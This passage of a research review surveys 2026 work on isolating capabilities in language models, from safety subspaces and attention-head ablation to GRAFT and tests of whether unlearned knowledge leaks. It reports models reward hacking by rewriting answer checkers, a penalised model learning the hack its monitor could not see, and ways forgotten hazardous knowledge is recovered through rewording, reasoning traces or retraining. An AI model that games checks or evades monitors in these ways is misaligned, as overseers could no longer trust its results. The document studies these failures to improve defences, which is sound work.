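| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Qwen, the alignment subspace preserved a little under half of each effect, and the random one about a fifth. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changing the weights along the alignment subspace's directions has a large effect whatever the model is learning. The Llama-2 figures fit that conclusion less well. The alignment subspace preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random one, but the figures for the gain in mathematics were closer, at 40% and 30%. This suggests that the subspace was specially connected with safety in that model, although the accuracies are rounded and the gains in mathematics were small.

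The practical test was to fine-tune a model on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then delete the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Deleting the alignment directions reduced mathematical ability more than deleting random directions did, and was no better at reducing harmfulness. Such a filter would therefore make a model safer mainly by removing the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

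Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthogonal directions of length one that span the main parts of two updates, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should make their overlap the largest. It never was, in any layer of any model. The mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped more.

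Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations and found that two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with mathematics prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the measure can miss a small difference that matters. If two sets of prompts each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. They accept that steering along a direction can control a given model's refusals, but they object to the stronger claim that such directions form a stable subspace devoted to safety, which an engineer could edit without affecting what else the model has learned. They tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in some more complicated way.

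### Abilities that depend on a few attention heads

Broad abilities, such as arithmetic, can depend on a small number of components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for one kind of task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and testing them one at a time is slow, so they switched off random groups and worked out from the results which heads were responsible.

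Suppose a model scores 80% on a task. The score drops to 50% without heads A and B, stays at 80% without B and C, and drops to 50% without A and C. Three tests of pairs show that A is worth 30 points and the others nothing. In general, the method fits

score ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the heads switched off,

with a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero. It assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 to 200 tests were enough to find damaging sets of heads, while removing the most important head five times in succession took 5,120.

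The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Bair and colleagues switched off five heads. General ability is an average over four benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Ability and model | Target task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | −49.0 | −1.8 |
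| Swearing, Llama-3.1-8B | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| Rhyming, Llama-3.1-8B | −18.3 | −2.7 |

The separation looks very clean, partly because Bair and colleagues first excluded "universal" heads, which harm many tasks at once when switched off. Switching off one of these in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 in general ability. The specialised heads are also not enough on their own, since a model that kept them but lost most of the others did poorly.

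Two attention heads accounted for most of the damage to mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier research had found that in a sum such as 44 + 19, one attends mainly to the first number and the other to the second. Without them the model can't do the sum, but it may still have the mechanism for adding. It might relearn to fetch the numbers some other way, so removing the heads may not remove the ability permanently.

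The results for hazardous knowledge suggest that a lower test score does not always mean that the targeted knowledge has been removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues could not find heads whose removal greatly lowered scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced the WMDP score to chance. It also reduced the score to chance on MMLU, which uses a similar format, but left scores on other language benchmarks intact. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of any subject.

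Removing heads can also improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested every head in three models with about 3 billion parameters. For each task, they took the ten heads whose removal helped most and tried removing every combination of up to three. They then measured the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 47.8% to 53.0% on code. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points, and some are too small to mean much. For example, a gain of 1.6 points on the code test is eight problems out of 500.

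Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model with two conflicting tasks to explain how training could produce a head whose removal improves performance on a task. Both tasks include an input U, which the model should ignore in the first task and multiply by a constant a in the second. The model has to use a single multiplier w for both, so U contributes an error of w² to the first task and (w − a)² to the second. Training settles on the compromise w = a/2. If a is 2, U contributes an error of 1 to each task.

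Nguyen and colleagues proved that, from small random starting weights, training concentrates each input in one of the model's three heads. With probability 4/9, the head that handles U handles neither of the other two inputs. Removing it then sets w to zero, which lowers the error on the first task to 0 and raises the error on the second to 4. The head is easy to locate and remove, but the second task still needs it. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains from removing heads in real language models. If it does, removing heads to improve arithmetic should make some other task worse. Their main results don't show whether this happens, because they cover only the task for which each set of heads was chosen.

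### Routing reward hacking into removable neurons

Gradient routing is a way to confine a behaviour as the model learns it, by controlling which parameters each training example can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applies it to reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score in a way the developers did not intend, such as rewriting a test instead of solving the problem. Developers can use a monitor to flag such attempts and lower their scores, but this can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

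GRAFT uses the monitor without changing any scores. It adds two equal sets of neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, to every MLP in a frozen model. Both are on while the model attempts the main tasks. If the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient. Otherwise, it updates both adapters. The model also trains with only the retain adapter on, so that this adapter learns to work by itself. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

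The main test used Qwen3-8B and a number game. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to write an expression that equals 98 and uses each number once. It also has to return the code that checks its answer, so it can cheat by returning a check that accepts any answer, or one that doesn't require each number to be used once. The monitor caught only the checks that accept any answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Attempts with reward hacking |
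|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter still in place | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The model trained with a penalty had switched from the hack that the monitor could see to removing the rule about the numbers. With GRAFT, the share of problems the model solved honestly rose from 60.2% to 79.2% after the deletion. (The main text reports a gain of about 16 points, not 19.) Preventative steering, with a vector computed from hacking and honest attempts, left more hacking and solved fewer problems than GRAFT. But when cheating was possible on only half the problems, the simpler method of telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then removing that instruction, did as well as GRAFT.

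The forget adapter learned something broader than the hack it was trained on. On a different set of programming problems, the model with the adapter hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the original model, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its code, a trick that was impossible in the number game. Deleting the adapter brought the rate down to 9.9%. In four other versions of the programming problems, the adapter had little effect on hacking, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter had evidently learned some useful skill as well.

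Ward and colleagues also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B learned from recordings of stronger models working on programming tasks. Half the recordings contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those were labelled. The GRAFT model never hacked on 99 new tasks, even though the prompt explicitly asked for hacks. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings each hacked about 30% of the time. The GRAFT model and the model trained on filtered recordings solved about the same number of tasks honestly.

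If the forget adapter held only the hacking learned in training, deleting it should have returned the hacking rate to about 30%, but the rate was zero. The retain adapter must have learned to work against hacking, perhaps to offset the forget adapter while both were running. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow instructions, which isn't always desirable. Without the special prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

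### When the monitor misses cases

The number game is a weak test of what happens to hacks the monitor can't detect, because the model trained with GRAFT never used any there. With both adapters on, the model earned full marks from the hack it had already found, so it could gain little by finding another. Six toy tasks for the very small model SmolLM2-135M tested this more directly. In one of them, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor didn't detect "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to say it consistently. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method, including hacks of the kind the monitor could not detect.

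Ward and colleagues then made the monitor less reliable, so that it flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. GRAFT produced less hacking than a penalty at every level, and often kept the rate low even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of them. However, it often did worse on the task itself. GRAFT also failed when hacking left too little honest work to learn from. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every problem, so the retain adapter had no honest solutions to train on.

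A monitor that misses hacks at random is less of a problem than one that misses a particular kind. In a toy addition task, swapping the words the monitor caught with the words it missed left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. GRAFT removes unflagged hacks only if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks generalises to them. The effects of training on insecure code spread to other conversations through the same tendency to generalise, and a developer can't easily tell in advance how far a given behaviour will spread.

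## How to test that isolated content does not leak into answers

A developer who has deleted a fact or switched off a module needs to check what the model still knows, and the result depends heavily on the test. For example, removing one attention head seemed to erase hazardous knowledge from two small Llama models, but it probably only disrupted their multiple-choice answers.

### The comparison with a model that never saw the content

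A leak test should compare the model with one that never saw the content, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can still guess correctly, especially when the wrong options are implausible. It may also give a confident answer where a refusal might be expected. When *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) asked for a book by an invented author, a model retrained without the text about that author confidently named *The Drowned Cathedral*. A refusal would have differed from the retrained model's behavior, and could even have hinted that something was hidden.

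Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this idea into an exact definition. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the other year been the true one. In symbols,

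I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning process, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers have to rely on performance. A simple score is

leakage = (accuracy after isolation − accuracy of the never-trained model) / (accuracy before isolation − accuracy of the never-trained model).

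Suppose a model scores 80% before isolation and 36% afterwards, and a model never trained on the content scores 25%. Leakage is (36 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.2, so a fifth of the improvement from learning the content remains after isolation. Dividing 36 by 80 would overstate leakage at almost half because it ignores this 25% baseline. If other texts imply some of the answers and the baseline is 33%, the same 36% gives a leakage of about 0.06.

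The score can also be negative, which means the model did worse than guessing. A model that got 15% on four-option questions would have a leakage of −0.18. Either it has stopped answering properly or it is avoiding the right options, which it can do only if it can still distinguish them from the wrong ones. Sampling error also makes small tests unreliable. With 200 questions, a true leakage of 0.2 could produce a score anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.35.

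The comparison is expensive because it requires a second training run. Researchers usually avoid this expense by working with small models or by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and using the model before fine-tuning as the comparison.

### Seven checks

No single test covers all the ways in which content can survive. A reasonable procedure runs these checks on the original model, the isolated model and the never-trained one:

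| Check | Failure it catches | What a good result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in several formats | The deletion blocked only one way of asking | Formats nobody tried |
| Paraphrases, translations and descriptions | The suppression depends on particular words | A more effective prompt |
| Multi-hop questions, with the content as first or second step | The model can use a fact it can't state | A general failure to chain facts |
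| Answers with written reasoning | The content returns in the reasoning | Use of the content that the model doesn't write down |
| Unrelated prompts | The content colours other answers | Rare effects |
| Relearning | The content is hidden, not removed | Hiding that retraining doesn't undo |
| General ability and neighbouring subjects | A damaged model passes for a clean one | Narrow losses that disappear in an average |

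Elhelo and colleagues found that models use different components for different question formats. In their tests, they put the right answer in each of the four positions in every multiple-choice question and paired every true statement with a false one. Without these controls, a model that always picked the first option, or called everything true, could appear to know or to have forgotten a fact.

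Rewording a question can be enough to bring content back. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* gives an example in which a paraphrased question still produced the full name of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, from models treated with four different unlearning methods. A fifth method changed the given name but left the surname. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft Research study that reached a similar conclusion by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, but this maximum is weak evidence of the typical rate. Tests should also include translations, which *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses alongside adversarial questions.

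*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) uses a harder kind of rewording, which describes a person or product without naming it and asks the model to pick another fact about the same subject. Even models that have unlearned nothing do worse on these questions. When a description replaced the name in questions about lesser-known entertainers, GPT-5.4 scored 20.6 percentage points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.7 points lower. A wrong answer to an indirect question is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the original model answered the same question correctly.

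Models often fail to chain two facts they know, so a multi-hop test should include only chains that the original model could complete. It should also use the isolated content as the first fact in some chains and the second in others, since an edit can work in one position and not the other.

Influence on unrelated prompts is the hardest to test, because there is no limit to what one could ask. Experimenters can look for the content's characteristic words where they don't belong, as the study of priming did. A stricter test, suggested by Deeb and Roger's definition, is to train some models on documents that give 1948 and others on documents that are identical except for giving 1949, isolate the content in all of them, and compare their answers to a wide range of prompts. Any consistent difference between the two groups would have to come from the fact. But this multiplies the amount of training,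 and an effect on one prompt in a million would still go unnoticed.

### Leakage through reasoning traces

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and removed content can leak into this text, called the reasoning trace. *R-TOFU* (2025), a benchmark built on invented authors, found that unlearning methods aimed only at final answers left substantial amounts of the forgotten material in the traces. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports the same for RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal vectors for the unwanted text. In an example from *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026), a model that had supposedly forgotten the author Kalkidan Abera began its reasoning by stating her nationality and the title of one of her books.

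A developer could hide the traces from users, but anyone with the weights could still read them, and the final answer may depend on their contents. To test this dependence, Maharjan and Liu applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B, asked it their indirect questions, and counted how often the subject it was supposed to have forgotten appeared in its trace.

| Qwen3-8B | Trace names the forgotten subject | Indirect questions right | Control questions right |
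|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.5% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Gradient difference | 89.6% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| NPO | 92.2% | 64.9% | 75.8% |

The model was evidently still identifying the subject and then using it to answer. The first column is convincing even without a never-trained model for comparison, because a model that had never read about someone could hardly write their name. The second column is harder to interpret because accuracy on the control questions also fell by about a quarter, so general damage probably explains much of the drop on the forgotten subjects.

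The contrast with direct questions is also weaker than it first appears. Maharjan and Liu scored direct answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. Gradient ascent and gradient difference barely reduced this overlap, from 0.311 to 0.272 and 0.282 respectively, so neither method had suppressed much. Only NPO, which reduced it to 0.112, clearly produced a model that failed when asked directly but kept the name in its reasoning.

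Searching the traces for forbidden names isn't enough to detect leaks. For obscure subjects, the unlearned models never wrote the name, yet they answered 60% to 90% of the indirect questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu think these models linked one attribute directly to another, without using the name.

Cleaning the traces can destroy the reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* proposed R²MU, which also disrupts the model's internal vectors during sensitive reasoning steps, and reported that general reasoning survived. When Maccoby and Wang tried R²MU on the invented authors, the reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the prompts about forgotten material (the forget set). The model repeated fragments endlessly and never reached an answer, so a test that only looked for leaked facts would give it a perfect score. The two results are compatible because the collapse occurred on the forget set,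 and *Reasoning Model Unlearning* reported on general reasoning.

Maccoby and Wang's alternative does not change the weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence, and when it detects a leak, the system cuts the trace there and inserts a trained vector that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. On their benchmark, this suppressed every leak in the answers and nearly every leak in the traces, with no collapse. The method can be useful for a company that runs the model itself, but the content stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the classifier.

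A tester should also try full, brief and no written reasoning. *R-TOFU* found that models which seemed to have forgotten something could still reveal it when a change of settings made them skip or shorten their reasoning.

Wrong final answers can make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tested unlearning on reasoning that a model had acquired through reinforcement learning. After unlearning, the model answered fewer questions correctly, but the probability it gave to the right final answer had risen, by a factor of about 2.7 per token in the version that changed all the weights. The model had become less likely to write out the correct solution, and this seems to have led it to wrong answers that it did not otherwise favour.

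### Leakage in training tokens

Accuracy on a quiz is a poor measure for small models, which can barely answer questions at all. *Beyond Data Filtering* instead converts the remaining knowledge into an amount of training text. The test used selective gradient masking on the English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the content to remove. Some of the Spanish text had no label and could update the whole network, and Shilov and colleagues measured how much of it had leaked into the parameters outside the reserved set:

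1. Train ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on Spanish.
2. Draw the curve that links the amount of Spanish text to the loss.
3. Measure the masked model's loss on Spanish after deleting the reserved parameters, and find the amount of text that gives the same loss on the curve.
4. Divide that amount by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training data.

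In the main example, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish text that the filter misses. A filter would need to catch roughly 99.87% of the about 720 million Spanish tokens to leave the model with as little Spanish as masking did.

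Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. In the 64-million-parameter model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish had no label. This is encouraging, but the largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. The amount of training text also grew with the models while the reserved region stayed the same size, so model size may not be the only cause of the drop. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary and much of its content with the rest of biology.

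The risk doesn't necessarily fall with the percentage either. If a large developer's data contained a billion unlabelled tokens of hazardous text, 0.7% would still be equivalent to 7 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

The figure of 965,000 may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make the model assign low probabilities to all Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model has kept much of what it learned about Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the output scores, but left the correction out of the leakage measure to keep it simple. A small adjustment might therefore recover some of the Spanish that the model appears to have lost.

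### Relearning

A relearning test trains the model a little further and measures how quickly the content comes back. Hidden content should come back faster than content that is gone, because training only has to undo the hiding instead of teaching the content from the beginning.

Shilov and colleagues tested their Wikipedia models, from which they had removed biology. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

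| How biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide a baseline for these numbers. A model trained without biology and three neighbouring subjects also needed 350 steps, whereas the RMU model needed only 50, which shows that most of the knowledge had stayed in its weights.

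The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general knowledge, which could have slowed its recovery. To check, Shilov and colleagues also started the filtered models' recovery from earlier checkpoints that were as weak as the masked model on general text. In this comparison, the masked model's recovery eventually matched that of the weakly filtered model. This is still a good result, but it suggests that the masked model had tied with the strictly filtered one partly because it was weaker in general.

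Other experimenters fix the amount of retraining and compare how much of the removed knowledge returns. Roland and colleagues retrained each of their larger models on about half a million tokens about the removed subject, regardless of model size or removal method, and kept the best checkpoint. This simulates an attacker with limited resources. With much more data, even a model trained on filtered text would learn the subject.

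A weakness of both designs is that they train the model on the content they are testing for. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others. For one dataset, they made the model unlearn the years of 785 twentieth-century events, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. The year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another, so if the model recovers the 157 years, it must have retained them after unlearning.

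Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, at strengths that lowered its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

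This ratio isn't the same as leakage, because it doesn't subtract what a model that never learned the material would score. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. If a never-trained model scored 25%, leakage would be about 0.83, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dataset of years, the model recovered the facts even after RMU had reduced it to guessing on material it was meant to keep.

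Deeb and Roger also checked the test itself. They made up birthdays for random names, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on four-fifths of the list. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, slightly above guessing, so retraining on some birthdays taught it little about the others. They then created a model that was certain to contain the answers. They trained birthdays into the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

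In the ordinary version of the birthday experiment, where training and unlearning could change any layer, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on newly taught facts may make unlearning look better than it is. This is a problem for much of the field, because researchers often use invented authors and birthdays so that they can easily compare the results with a model that was never trained on them.

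Recovering little of the content doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact by a different mechanism, undoing the hiding for some facts would leave the others hidden. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult, and a tester who gives up too early will wrongly conclude that the content was removed. Deeb and Roger overcame one such method by trying many more training settings. Their test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a skill like programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

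Newer methods have not solved the problem. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) write in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that adversarial prompts or relearning can still often recover the target knowledge after the leading methods have been applied. They suggest this is partly because these methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

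Relearning shows through a model's behaviour that knowledge has survived. In their second study of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of public models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, and that the best-generalising unlearning appeared to work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. In this case the trigger is cybersecurity text, which disrupts the model's internal processing.

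凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, in which a model chooses a letter from A to D. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. On most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability.

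The knowledge was inaccessible for different reasons. Some models, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, behaved as if something were disrupting their intermediate computations whenever the subject came up. Others seemed to reach the right answer partway through their layers and then suppress it close to the output.

The probability test alone can't show that a model still has its knowledge of cybersecurity. A model never trained on the subject could also rank many right answers first because they sound plausible, and testing such a model would show how many. Reversing the changes gives stronger evidence. For two of the methods, cancelling the disturbance raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling a disturbance can't teach a model cybersecurity, so the knowledge must have been there already. In several models, returning a few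 dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also restored some of the right answers.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an exploratory study from 2024, had reached a similar conclusion about RMU. It found that the method works mostly by filling the residual stream with junk when the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk restored most of the coherence and a significant part, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. RMU may therefore remove a little of the knowledge while hiding much of it. The newer study doesn't prove that its remaining nine models lack the knowledge either, because a different test might still find it.

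Whether hiding knowledge is enough, rather than removing it, depends on who has the model's weights. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard to reach, and a company that keeps its model on its own computers can add other safeguards. Hiding knowledge offers much less protection when anyone can download the model.

### Telling damage from removal

A broken model also fails questions about the removed subject. After Maharjan and Liu applied NPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it answered 35.0% of the indirect questions about forgotten subjects correctly, which looks like much better forgetting than Qwen's 64.9%. But Llama had forgotten the target mainly by getting worse at everything. It answered only 36.5% of the control questions correctly, and its perplexity on a separate check of general ability had risen from 4.7 to 82.

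The comparison model should therefore have about the same general capability as the isolated one. One way to arrange this is to use earlier checkpoints from the filtered models, as Shilov and colleagues did. Tests on neighbouring subjects are also necessary, because an overall average can hide a loss of ability in a narrow area.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are not enough either, because they can miss the damage that steering a model's activations does to its written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt*, when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, so a person or another model has to grade what it writes.

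### When the prompt supplies the content

None of these checks includes pasting the removed material into the prompt, because that would test whether the model can read and reason, which isolation is supposed to preserve, rather than what its weights contain. A model that has never read a virology paper can still summarise one that a user provides, and may be able to follow its instructions. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to be vulnerable to users who supply dangerous information this way, as filtered models already are. This vulnerability matters a great deal for misuse, but even perfect removal would not prevent it.

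Supplying the content in the prompt is still useful as a control. Suppose a model can no longer identify the river that runs through the hometown of a person it was meant to forget. If it answers correctly when given the town, it can still connect the town to its river, and it probably failed earlier because the hometown was missing. If it still fails, the deletion has damaged something else.
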